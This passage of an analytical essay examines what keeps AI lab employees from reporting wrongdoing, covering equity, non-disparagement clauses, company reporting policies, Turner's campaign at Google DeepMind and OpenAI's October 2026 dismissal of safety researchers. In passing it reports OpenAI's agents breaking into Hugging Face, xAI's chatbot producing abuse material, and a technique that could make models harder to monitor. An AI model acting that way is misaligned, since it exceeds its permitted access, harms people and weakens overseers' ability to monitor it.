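| Silence of colleagues | *M*, *S*, *p* | Legal recognition of escrows; a duty on every witness |
| Uncertainty and effort | *K* | Free legal advice; one office that takes every report |

Loyalty to a friend lowers *V*, because correcting the problem would hurt him, and guilt may turn *M* negative. Colleagues' silence lowers *M*, because an employee who thinks reporting is someone else's job gets less relief from doing it herself. It also raises *S*, because she would be alone, and may lower *p* if managers find a lone witness easy to ignore.

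Anti-retaliation law mostly affects the expected loss from retaliation, *q*(*L* − *wA*), which is 54 of the 94 points that hold the evaluator back. Research discussed by Al-Thani and Wright (2026) suggests that this part of the decision matters, since it found that higher expected losses from retaliation discourage reporting and stronger protections or incentives encourage it. But *w* is low in practice, because only about a quarter of employees who complain to OSHA get a settlement or a favorable ruling.

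The federal surveys give less reason to think that informing employees of their rights leads more of them to report wrongdoing. In 1992, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board, employees who had reported wrongdoing were no more likely than those who had seen it and stayed silent to say their agency had informed them of their rights. Of all respondents, 79% said their agency had never done so. By 2010, 55% agreed that their agency had educated them about their rights, yet the share of observers who told someone with the power to act had hardly changed. This isn't a clean test, because the two questions differed and other things changed too. But if ignorance of the law had been a major barrier, so much more training would probably have had a visible effect.

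Training may improve employees' opinion of the law more than their willingness to use it. In 2010, 74% of employees who said their agency had taught them their rights considered the protections adequate, compared with 14% of those who said it had not. Some of this gap probably exists because better-run agencies both train their staff and deserve their trust. More than half of all respondents considered the protections adequate, but only 42% felt they could disclose wrongdoing without worrying that it would make their lives harder. Some evidently trusted the law but still feared trouble, as one would expect if *S* is large.

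A statute can give employees somewhere else to report a problem that their manager would rather hide, but it can't make the manager fix it. A second place to report raises *p* only if the office that receives the reports can deal with them. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock markets and pays cash rewards for tips, received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 people sort them, which would mean at least 500 tips each. A law that doubled the number of tips without adding staff could make each one less likely to succeed. Beri and Baker recommend that a regulator of AI companies have enough staff to process tips well, which would raise *p*. They also recommend an advice service for people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation, which would lower *K* if the advice is good.

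A duty to report is the main legal tool for overcoming loyalty. It lets an employee tell a friend she has reported that she had no choice, and it stops each of a dozen witnesses from assuming that reporting is someone else's job. But federal ethics rules already require employees to disclose waste, fraud, abuse and corruption, and about half of those who saw wrongdoing in 2010 probably told nobody who could act. Punishing people who break the duty might make others take it seriously, but it would also give someone who has already waited a month a reason never to reveal what she knows.

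California's AI law does more than ban retaliation. Its rule on causation raises *w*, its temporary court orders reduce *L*, and its anonymous channel can lower both *q* and *S*. The required monthly updates may raise *p* if the company has progress to describe.

The Merit Systems Protection Board ended its 2011 report with the words "the law cannot do it alone". It expected that a workplace where reports make a real difference would encourage more disclosures than any remedy for retaliation. That expectation is plausible, and the Board had no obvious reason to play down the law, since it decides retaliation cases. But it relied mainly on what employees said would influence them, which is weak evidence for ranking the barriers.

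### A study that could rank the barriers

To find out which barrier matters most, researchers would have to include people who stay silent, change one barrier at a time, and record people's beliefs before they see any wrongdoing, since those beliefs may change afterwards.

A very large employer could assign its offices to different schemes at random. In some offices, an independent fund would promise a year's salary within weeks to anyone punished for reporting, which works like a higher *w*. In others, an outside investigator would answer every report within 30 days and tell the whole office what had changed, which should raise *p*. Some offices would get both schemes, and the rest neither. If the invented numbers are roughly right, reporting would rise much more in the offices with both schemes than the two separate effects added together.

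The researchers would have to ask everyone, confidentially, what wrongdoing they had seen and whom they had told. Counting reports would not be enough, because a good scheme may also deter wrongdoing and leave less to report. The researchers would need answers from about 3,100 employees who had seen wrongdoing to have an 80% chance of detecting a combined effect 10 percentage points larger than the sum of the separate ones. At the rates of observation and response in the 2010 federal survey, nearly 50,000 employees would have to take part, and more if people in the same office tend to behave alike.

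The researchers cannot assign friendships at random, so they would have to test loyalty differently. They could add a truly anonymous channel in half of the offices, which would protect the reporter but not the friend being reported. Suppose some employees in those offices had said beforehand that they would hate to get a colleague in trouble. If they stayed silent about friends but readily reported strangers, loyalty would be the likely reason.

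Few employers would volunteer for such a study, since it would estimate how much wrongdoing they had failed to hear about. A government could run one in its own agencies. The Merit Systems Protection Board already surveys enough federal employees, but it has never combined its surveys with a randomized change in how agencies handle reports.

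## How equity, contracts and a small job market affect AI lab employees

None of the surveys above covers AI lab employees separately, so they don't show how often these employees report the wrongdoing they see. Their jobs differ from federal employees' jobs in ways that could keep them quiet. Company shares make up much of their pay, some have signed promises not to criticize their employer, and only a few companies do the same work. But shares can also make an employee rich enough to risk her job, and rare skills can make her hard to replace.

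### How shares become money

An AI lab usually promises a new employee shares, or rights to shares, that she earns by staying. On a schedule common in the technology industry, a quarter of them vest, or become hers, after the first year, and the rest vest in small installments over the next three. If she resigns or loses her job, she forfeits the unvested part. She normally keeps the vested part, unless her contract lets the company take it back (a clawback).

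Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because they are not traded on an exchange and the company can usually block a private sale. It may occasionally hold a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff at a fixed price. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. It can therefore hurt an employee by excluding her, even if she keeps all her shares.

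Suppose the evaluator joined a year ago and her block is now worth $4 million. A colleague who also knows about the skipped test joined six years ago and has kept $5 million from tender offers. Both think they would have a 30% chance of being fired for reporting the skipped test.

| | Evaluator | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the bank | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Vested shares, not yet sold | $1 million | $1 million |
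| Unvested shares | $3 million | $1 million |
| Expected loss of unvested shares | $900,000 | $300,000 |

Her expected loss is nine times her savings, while his is 6% of his. If both lost their jobs, he could probably live on his savings for good, but she would need a salary within a year despite being a millionaire on paper. Equity is therefore most likely to deter recent hires from reporting wrongdoing, and its effect should weaken after each tender offer unless the company keeps granting new shares.

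Having money doesn't mean the colleague will speak. He can also afford to resign without telling anyone why, which is less trouble.

### When one report costs everyone money

An AI lab employee whose report delays a model could make her colleagues poorer, which a federal employee who reports waste rarely does. Suppose the evaluator's company has 3,000 employees who hold an average of $2 million in shares. If her report delays the next model by three months and investors then value the company 5% lower, the average colleague loses $100,000, and the staff together lose $300 million.

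Friends who would have admired her for standing up to a manager may feel differently once her report costs them the deposit on a house. In the earlier rule for one employee's decision, this raises *S*, the social cost of reporting, and her guilt about their loss may lower *M*, the moral relief. The dozen people who know about the missing test also have a reason to hope nobody mentions it before the next tender offer.

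Something like this may have affected OpenAI's staff in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. His dismissal had put in doubt a pending tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion. The signers had other reasons, including loyalty to Altman and anger at how little the board had explained, so the letter doesn't show that they acted for money. But anyone who agreed with the board would have had to oppose nearly all their colleagues while those colleagues' payout was at risk.

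Shares also give employees a reason to report. Suppose the press has a 50% chance of discovering the false safety report, and its discovery would cut the company's value by 40%. If someone reports the problem first, the company corrects it and loses only 5%. Reporting therefore reduces the expected loss for shareholders as a group from 20% to 5%.

The evaluator would still lose money by reporting. If she stays silent, her shares are worth $3.2 million on average. If she reports, they are worth about $2.9 million, because of the 30% risk that she forfeits the unvested ones. Her colleague, with the same beliefs, would gain slightly by reporting, with shares worth $1.615 million instead of $1.6 million. Shares make both of them care about the company's future, but the evaluator has far more in unvested shares to lose.

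An employee who plans to sell shares in next month's tender offer benefits if a problem stays hidden until after the sale. As with the faulty home battery, owning shares gives employees a financial reason to report harm to outsiders only to the extent that the company would have to pay for that harm.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep their vested equity, according to The Information. The agreement barred them from ever criticizing the company. Vox, which broke the story that month, reported that the agreement also forbade them to mention its existence.

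Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left that spring. He risked losing about $2 million in vested equity, which was 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. He later described his decision on the forum LessWrong.

After Vox published its story, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Days later, Vox published company documents that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or keep them out of share sales. Altman had signed the documents, though that doesn't prove he had read those clauses.

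OpenAI then told former employees that, whether or not they had signed, it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticize the company, except where that promise was mutual. In June 2024 it said that former employees could sell in tender offers on the same terms as current employees.

The agreements worked because departing employees stood to lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI had little else to threaten them with, since they had already resigned and forfeited their unvested shares. The secrecy probably helped too, since people who could not mention the agreement could not easily find out how many others resented it.

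According to a LessWrong post cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. These figures are weak evidence of how many people the agreements silenced, because many of the 500 may have had nothing critical to say, and those whom OpenAI released by letter had little reason to announce it. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that some people will risk most of what they own to stay free to speak, but one case isn't enough to estimate how rare such people are.

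In July 2024, insiders raised concerns that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI denied ever trying to block such disclosures and that it published its whistleblowing policy a few months later. Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI now says it uses such clauses only in specific cases where both sides agree not to criticize each other.

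These reforms protect vested equity, but unvested equity remains at risk because most OpenAI staff work "at will", meaning the company can generally dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. Transformer notes that dismissed staff could lose lucrative future payouts. A court could include lost shares in the damages for an unlawful dismissal, but the two sides could argue for months over what a private company's shares are worth.

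### Lifetime silence at Google DeepMind

In November 2026, a similar dispute arose at Google DeepMind, this time over employment contracts. The Washington Post reported on November 3 that it had seen a British employee's contract with a non-disparagement clause that continued indefinitely after the job ended. Two current employees told the paper that such terms made it harder to inform the public about the possible consequences of AI. They asked for anonymity because they feared the company's reaction.

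Dozens of staff had discussed the clause on an internal platform, and some posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the Post's report. Google replied that it does not enforce such restrictions against former employees and had removed the part about them from new contracts. The staff want the old contracts changed too, which Google has not done. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

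A contract clause can't lawfully block every report. In Britain, a contract term is void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include a warning that someone's health or safety is in danger. Workers can make such a disclosure to their employer or a regulator and, under much stricter conditions, to the press. In the United States, companies may not use contracts to stop people from telling the SEC about possible violations of securities law, and California's AI law protects the specific disclosures it lists.

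In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind said that its contract clauses limit only public disclosure, and that employees can freely raise concerns internally or with regulators. In 2026 it reported no changes.

Non-disparagement clauses still forbid public criticism that is not a protected disclosure. For example, a former researcher who said in an interview that Google is moving too fast, based on facts anyone can look up, would probably not be making a protected disclosure.

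The staff complain that the clause deters people even if Google never uses it. "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people," one employee told the Post, as quoted in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). An intent to intimidate is hard to prove, since companies often reuse old contract language without thinking about it. The deterrent effect is easier to believe. Suppose the researcher sees a 1% chance that Google will change its mind and sue, and a lawsuit would cost her £200,000 to defend. Her expected loss is £2,000, which is a lot for an interview that pays her nothing. She also can't be sure where a protected warning ends and disparagement begins.

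Companies do sometimes enforce these terms. After Meta's former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta. According to the Future of Life Institute, she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. At a public event in London, according to Transformer, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook and let the other speaker answer.

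Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what employees say. As Spider's Web notes, an employee who criticizes her employer may have misjudged the risk or missed the wider context, and the public may be unable to tell. Labs also have secrets to protect, but a confidentiality clause already covers these. OpenAI (2026) forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, and does not need to forbid criticism to do so. If a former employee's criticism is mistaken, a company as large as Google can answer it.

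Google gives up little by promising not to enforce the clause, but it would also give up little by deleting it. An employee who asked for the deletion by herself would signal that she may have something to say, so it is a natural demand for a group to make.

### Few employers, scarce skills

Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and many of their researchers have studied, worked or lived together. If an employee goes to the authorities, every possible employer could hear about it, which makes blacklisting more plausible than in most industries.

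Some insiders expect this kind of treatment. In an anonymous survey quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies*, one wrote that using official channels would "likely result in subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI doesn't say how many people answered, so the quotation shows that the fear exists but not how common it is.

Scarce skills can have the opposite effect. In 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. A researcher who attracts offers like that is hard to punish, because her employer knows a competitor would hire her. California also bans most non-compete clauses, so she can start the new job right away.

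A rival offer matters most if it replaces the shares the evaluator would forfeit. With no chance of such an offer, her expected loss would be $900,000. Her chance might be 20%, which would reduce the expected loss to $720,000. A star researcher with the same shares and an 80% chance would expect to lose only $180,000. A competitor might also hesitate to hire either of them, even if it welcomed another lab's exposure, because they might expose it next.

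People who have spoken up have had mixed outcomes. AIWI documents six named cases from AI and large technology companies. Three of these people founded organizations that now work on AI accountability, perhaps by choice or perhaps because they lacked job offers. One still works for the company where they raised concerns. Another, Lukasz Krupski of Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. We can't tell from six well-known cases what happens to most people who speak up.

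Seniority and reputation probably matter a great deal. Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher, signed the 2024 open letter on AI risks under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, and AIWI still lists him there. The signatories who were working at OpenAI at the time signed anonymously.

Junior staff have little of this leverage. Competitors don't know them by name and will rely on references from the same managers they reported for wrongdoing. Visa holders may have even less. In the United States, someone on an H-1B work visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. An investigation could easily last longer, so even a good legal claim might come too late to keep her in the country.

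Contractors usually have no shares to lose, but they are easy to replace, and California's AI law doesn't protect them. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI asks them to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it is an emergency or involves an OpenAI employee. That employer may depend on OpenAI for business. Still, people with little bargaining power do sometimes speak up. In 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI workers who label training data told reporters that the company's chatbot had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request, according to AIWI. They spoke anonymously, and with that many sources it would have been hard to single anyone out.

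A union could give ordinary employees some of the leverage star researchers have individually. On November 12, 2026, two British unions asked a government committee to confirm they had enough support for a ballot at Google DeepMind, where about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles would qualify. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a report by WIRED, says the staff object to military contracts. A union official said management had ignored them, while Google said it had acted in good faith. If the unions succeed, they could ask Google to delete the lifetime clause from the old contracts, so no employee would have to make the request alone.

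### The companies' reporting policies

The Future of Life Institute compared companies' whistleblowing policies using evidence up to June 3, 2026. It scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as anonymous channels and protection for people who report breaches of a safety framework. The earlier scores come from the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Company | Is the policy public? | Score, late 2025 | Score, mid-2026 |
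|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its safety framework | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No, but Google's code of conduct is | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | No, but a summary is | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5 in 2026, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero, which means that the Institute found no information to score.

The differences between the top three are too small to mean much, and Google's score is based largely on its own survey answers. OpenAI got no points for anonymous two-way communication, which looks like a mistake, because its policy describes a hotline through which investigators can question a reporter without learning who she is. Google scored 9 out of 10 for making clear that contracts can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing, five months before its staff's protest became public. The score and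 the protest can both be justified, because a company can leave reports to regulators unrestricted and still forbid public criticism.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, revised in January 2026, is the most detailed public one. It forbids "intentionally isolating" someone for raising a concern, so it covers some informal retaliation. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It may also contact the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask about retaliation.

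Concerns about AI safety follow a different procedure, which OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation. The compliance team consults experts to find out whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If the evaluator disclosed the false safety report, her complaint would be about misconduct, because the falsehood breaks the law. But if her managers had openly decided to launch a model with weak safeguards, the compliance team could conclude that the right people had weighed the risk and end its review there. That outcome isn't unreasonable, because many safety decisions are matters of judgment, but it is still likely to confirm the belief that reporting changes nothing.

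*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) found that OpenAI had fully or partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The policy didn't mention the monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or yearly notices that California requires. OpenAI may provide them anyway, but employees couldn't tell from the policy. AIWI also warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court beyond what the law requires.

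Anthropic first published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025 and expanded it in early 2026. Under the first version, anonymous reports that the company had broken its own safety framework went to the executive responsible for that framework, or to the company's president if they concerned that executive, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Both are senior managers, so an employee who thinks leadership has approved a breach has reason to doubt that either would correct it. The newer version adds reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. A separate internal policy covers other lawbreaking.

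None of the companies scored points for measuring how well its reporting system works, for example by tracking how many reports lead to retaliation. Employees would learn more about whether reporting is safe or useful from such figures than from more promises. AIWI's interviews suggest that many insiders don't know or understand their company's system. One found it uncomfortable to ask about the procedures. A former insider said that managers would automatically learn who had taken part in training on reporting, which could deter employees from attending.

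How a company investigates leaks can also undermine its promise of anonymity. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and email, and used it to identify employees who had seen information that later appeared in the press. The tool was for finding leaks, and OpenAI says it can't trace anonymous hotline reports, but employees would have to trust the company not to use the tool to identify people who use the hotline.

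### What a stock market listing would change

If a private lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic listed its shares on a stock exchange, employees could sell vested shares on most trading days after a waiting period, often about six months. The company would no longer decide who may take part in a sale. If the evaluator lost her job, she could sell her $1 million in vested shares and live on the money, but she would still forfeit $3 million in unvested shares.

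A listing would also let colleagues see the share price every day. The price could drop on the morning a report becomes public, and everyone would know the report was the reason. At a private company, a delayed model may not affect the value of anyone's shares until the next funding round.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would also start to protect the staff. It covers reports of securities fraud, certain other frauds and violations of SEC rules. A report to a supervisor is enough, whereas the later Dodd-Frank Act, which offers more generous remedies, protects only people who have reported to the SEC, as AIWI notes the Supreme Court has held. The company also could not force a Sarbanes-Oxley claim into private arbitration.

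Sarbanes-Oxley wasn't written for dangerous AI, so an employee would have to present her concern as a report of fraud. Transformer suggests that AI staff might be able to do this under existing financial rules. The evaluator's case would fit quite well, because investors could lose money if they relied on a false claim that the company had tested its model. The act would protect her even in a state with no AI law. It would do little for an employee whose company had described its risks truthfully and launched the model anyway. The evaluator would also have a poor chance of winning a ruling, as do most people who take Sarbanes-Oxley complaints to OSHA.

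Contractual restrictions on staff can remain after a company goes public. Google and Meta had both been listed for years when Google DeepMind's staff protested against their lifetime clause and Meta went to arbitration over a memoir.

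## How mission, close ties and open dissent affect AI lab employees

A shared aim, as well as money and contracts, ties people to AI labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they want to build powerful AI safely, and many of their staff joined because they want that too. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that its mission "has been central to our lives". People who care that much might keep a company's secrets to protect it, or expose its failures for the same reason.

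### The less careful rival

An employee who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe may also think her own company is less likely to cause one than its competitors. She may then believe that her silence protects the public, because a report could delay her company and let a more dangerous competitor take the lead.

Suppose the evaluator puts the risk of a disaster at 1% if her company leads and 3% if its rival does. The rival has a 40% chance of leading, which makes the overall risk 1.8%. If she reports the skipped test, her company will improve its testing and halve its own risk to 0.5%, but the delay will make the rival more likely to lead.

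| Rival's chance of leading after her report | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| 45% | 1.6% |
| 52% | 1.8% |
| 60% | 2.0% |

On these numbers, she should report if the delay adds less than 12 percentage points to the rival's chance of leading, but nobody could reliably estimate how much it would add. She also knows the rival mostly as an outsider, and its staff may believe they are the careful ones.

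Fear of a rival might justify keeping quiet about a problem that would take months to fix, but it doesn't justify helping her company hide the lie in its safety report. The company has already launched the model and could correct the report without delaying anything.

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026), a former research scientist at the lab, makes a similar objection to Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive. Hassabis defended dropping the lab's ban on weapons work by saying that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values win out. Turner replies that even someone who accepts this could supply the military under a contract that rules out certain uses.

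### Saving influence for later

Employees may also stay quiet to keep their influence. An evaluator may decide not to report her manager because she could lose her place in the meetings where people decide how to test the next model, which could be far more dangerous. But the model after that will probably be more dangerous still, so the same reasoning could keep her quiet for her whole career.

According to Turner, Hassabis came to rely on a "seat at the table" after Google refused to put DeepMind under a semi-independent board. Turner thinks this has achieved little. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, and Turner found no binding restriction in the terms. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. He also notes that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so people inside the company do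 sometimes change its decisions.

Turner has a good test for people who say they are saving their influence. That motive would explain why they avoid a public statement that would hurt them, but not why they refuse to help privately when it would do them no harm. By this test, the evaluator could avoid going to the press and still ask at the next meeting where the missing result is.

People who try to change a company through private talks have their own reason to keep its secrets. In September 2026 The Information published an article about a technique that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source and say the article undermined their work on limits that several companies would accept. They were answering an accusation, so they had an obvious interest in saying this, but it is believable because companies soon stop negotiating with people who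 leak.

Employees have friends at other companies too. Before OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. They had already started a paper together. Someone who exposes a colleague in a circle like this may lose friends at several organizations. But unlike most employees with doubts about their company, she will also know outside experts who can tell her whether her concern is serious.

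### When reporting is the loyal act

An employee who reveals a danger at a company that exists to make AI safe can say that she is the one being loyal. This fits Packer's finding that people who identify strongly with a group raise objections when they think it is harming itself. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety committees and urged their former coworkers to keep holding the company to its mission.

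A stated mission is most useful to a critic when it contains a specific promise. In 2018 Jeff Dean, then a senior Google researcher and later its chief scientist, signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner could therefore ask Dean to keep his word without first having to convince him that such weapons were wrong. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, but he was still at Google when Google signed its own deal with the Pentagon. He left in August to found a startup, and Turner says no public information links his departure to the deal.

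Managers can also rewrite the promise. Google's 2018 principles listed weapons among the applications it would not pursue. In February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles that dropped the list. After that, an employee who objected to a military contract could still call it a mistake, but could no longer show that Google had broken its own rule. California's AI law has a similar weakness because much of its protection depends on safety frameworks that the companies write themselves.

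A shared mission also does little to resolve a dispute when both sides appeal to it. OpenAI said that it strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, but that it had dismissed them over how they handled information.

### A thousand signatures

AI lab employees criticized their industry openly in 2026. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak and colleagues say 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI.

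Others resigned. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that by September Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and that several researchers still at the company endorsed his concerns. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) mentions multiple Google employees who publicly said they had resigned over the Pentagon deal. Turner knew of only one besides himself, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Some critics stayed. DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch told a reporter that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the deal, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

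Staff may have changed some decisions at OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Curi also reports that employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. Her sources say executives were already adapting to a political backlash against AI, so the changes might have happened without pressure from employees.

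Most AI lab employees are probably not afraid to say that AI is dangerous, but reporting a specific breach is much harder. A person who signs a petition reveals no confidential facts, accuses no colleague, and is joined by a thousand others. Some executives had called for a slowdown themselves. The evaluator and her manager could both have signed the July letter sincerely. But to report the skipped test, she would have to use confidential records and accuse her manager, perhaps alone.

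Coxon's case falls somewhere in between. He criticized a particular company, but only after giving up his job. The colleagues who endorsed him took a different risk because they still worked there, although they didn't have to speak first.

An open letter can take the place of a disclosure. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a cycle in which executives lose interest in a safety team, its idealistic members talk to a reporter or sign a letter, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganization. Signers can warn the public in general terms without revealing which test went wrong. They may feel they have done their duty, but regulators have nothing specific to investigate.

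### Turner's campaign inside Google DeepMind

Turner gives an unusually detailed account of objecting inside an AI lab. In January 2026, after federal officers killed two people in Minneapolis, he tried to get Google to stop selling cloud services to immigration agencies. Within weeks he was also trying to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose, which he thought would permit autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

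- In February, at Dean's suggestion, he wrote to the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. None replied.
- Later that month he posted a warning in an internal discussion channel, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He noted their names and privately asked them to sign a petition to Dean. About 250 people signed within a day or two.
- In March senior managers assured him that Google's leaders would never sign such a deal. He circulated a memo arguing that they probably would, and wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body.
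- On April 1 he sent the proposal straight to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them passed him to their own staff, who liked it but expected an answer to take months. When he pressed the two again, they didn't reply.
- In late April the press reported that Google had signed. Turner says the company never announced the deal to its staff.

More than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. IBTimes UK reports that the company signed within hours.

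The hearts in the discussion channel showed people who had worried privately that more than a hundred colleagues agreed with them, and let Turner find those most likely to sign. So the silence of colleagues was fairly easy to overcome, but getting an answer from management was much harder.

Turner writes that he was sometimes scared, but he describes no punishment for organizing the petition or messaging the chief executive. His story is therefore close to a pure case of futility, since he could object fairly safely but still failed. Hundreds of colleagues who signed with him saw the same result. His campaign may have had some effect, though. He quotes a New York Times report that Google employees' signatures on the brief for Anthropic made some officials more wary of relying on Google.

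This is one person's account, and Turner tells readers that they can't verify how he characterizes people. He infers, mainly from the lack of binding limits in the deal, that Dean never threatened to resign. He also acknowledges that the policy staff may have had a good reason not to answer him.

Turner was also opposing a decision that seems to have been lawful, and Google's leaders, who knew what they were deciding, could simply disagree with him. An employee who reports a hidden breach might have more success, because she may tell leaders something they don't know or something the law obliges them to correct. But a colleague who saw Turner's proposal fail might not make that distinction when deciding whether to report a skipped test.

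Turner then left without another job, having turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Google lost one of the people most willing to complain, as Hirschman would have predicted.

### The October dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examine its internal records of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a program manager who had coined the term "pacing", which gave the July letter its name.

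The timing of the dismissals looked bad for OpenAI. On September 12 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. On September 29 Brockman signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an external auditor or evaluator. The dismissals became public two days later. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for doing so. They help whistleblowers, so they are not neutral.

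OpenAI initially said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On October 8 the three published their letter, and each posted an explanation on X. These accounts are our only source for the reasons OpenAI gave each of them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
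|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organizations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to end it, opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

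Korbak said OpenAI gave him the reason for his dismissal only orally, with no details of what he had said or when. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Korbak and colleagues also mentioned a rumor about a memo to the board, which they said OpenAI never raised with them. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to outside evaluators, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and set clear rules for working with outside groups.

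OpenAI responded on October 9 that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators. In these statements, it did not say what any of the three had done. METR declined to comment.

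Both sides could be partly right about the rules. OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on confidential information, but nobody may have worked out how it applied to an unprecedented investigation. They also disagree on how many violations there were. Korbak says he heard only one reason, while OpenAI describes a pattern.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree most about motive. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". Proving every violation would not refute him, because a company can overlook the same conduct in people it finds less troublesome. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated employees who broke the same rules but did not argue for outside oversight. Only OpenAI has those records, and it may have legal and privacy reasons for not publishing them. The researchers also have good reason to describe their own conduct favorably. Outsiders cannot tell from the public evidence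 whose account is closer to the truth.

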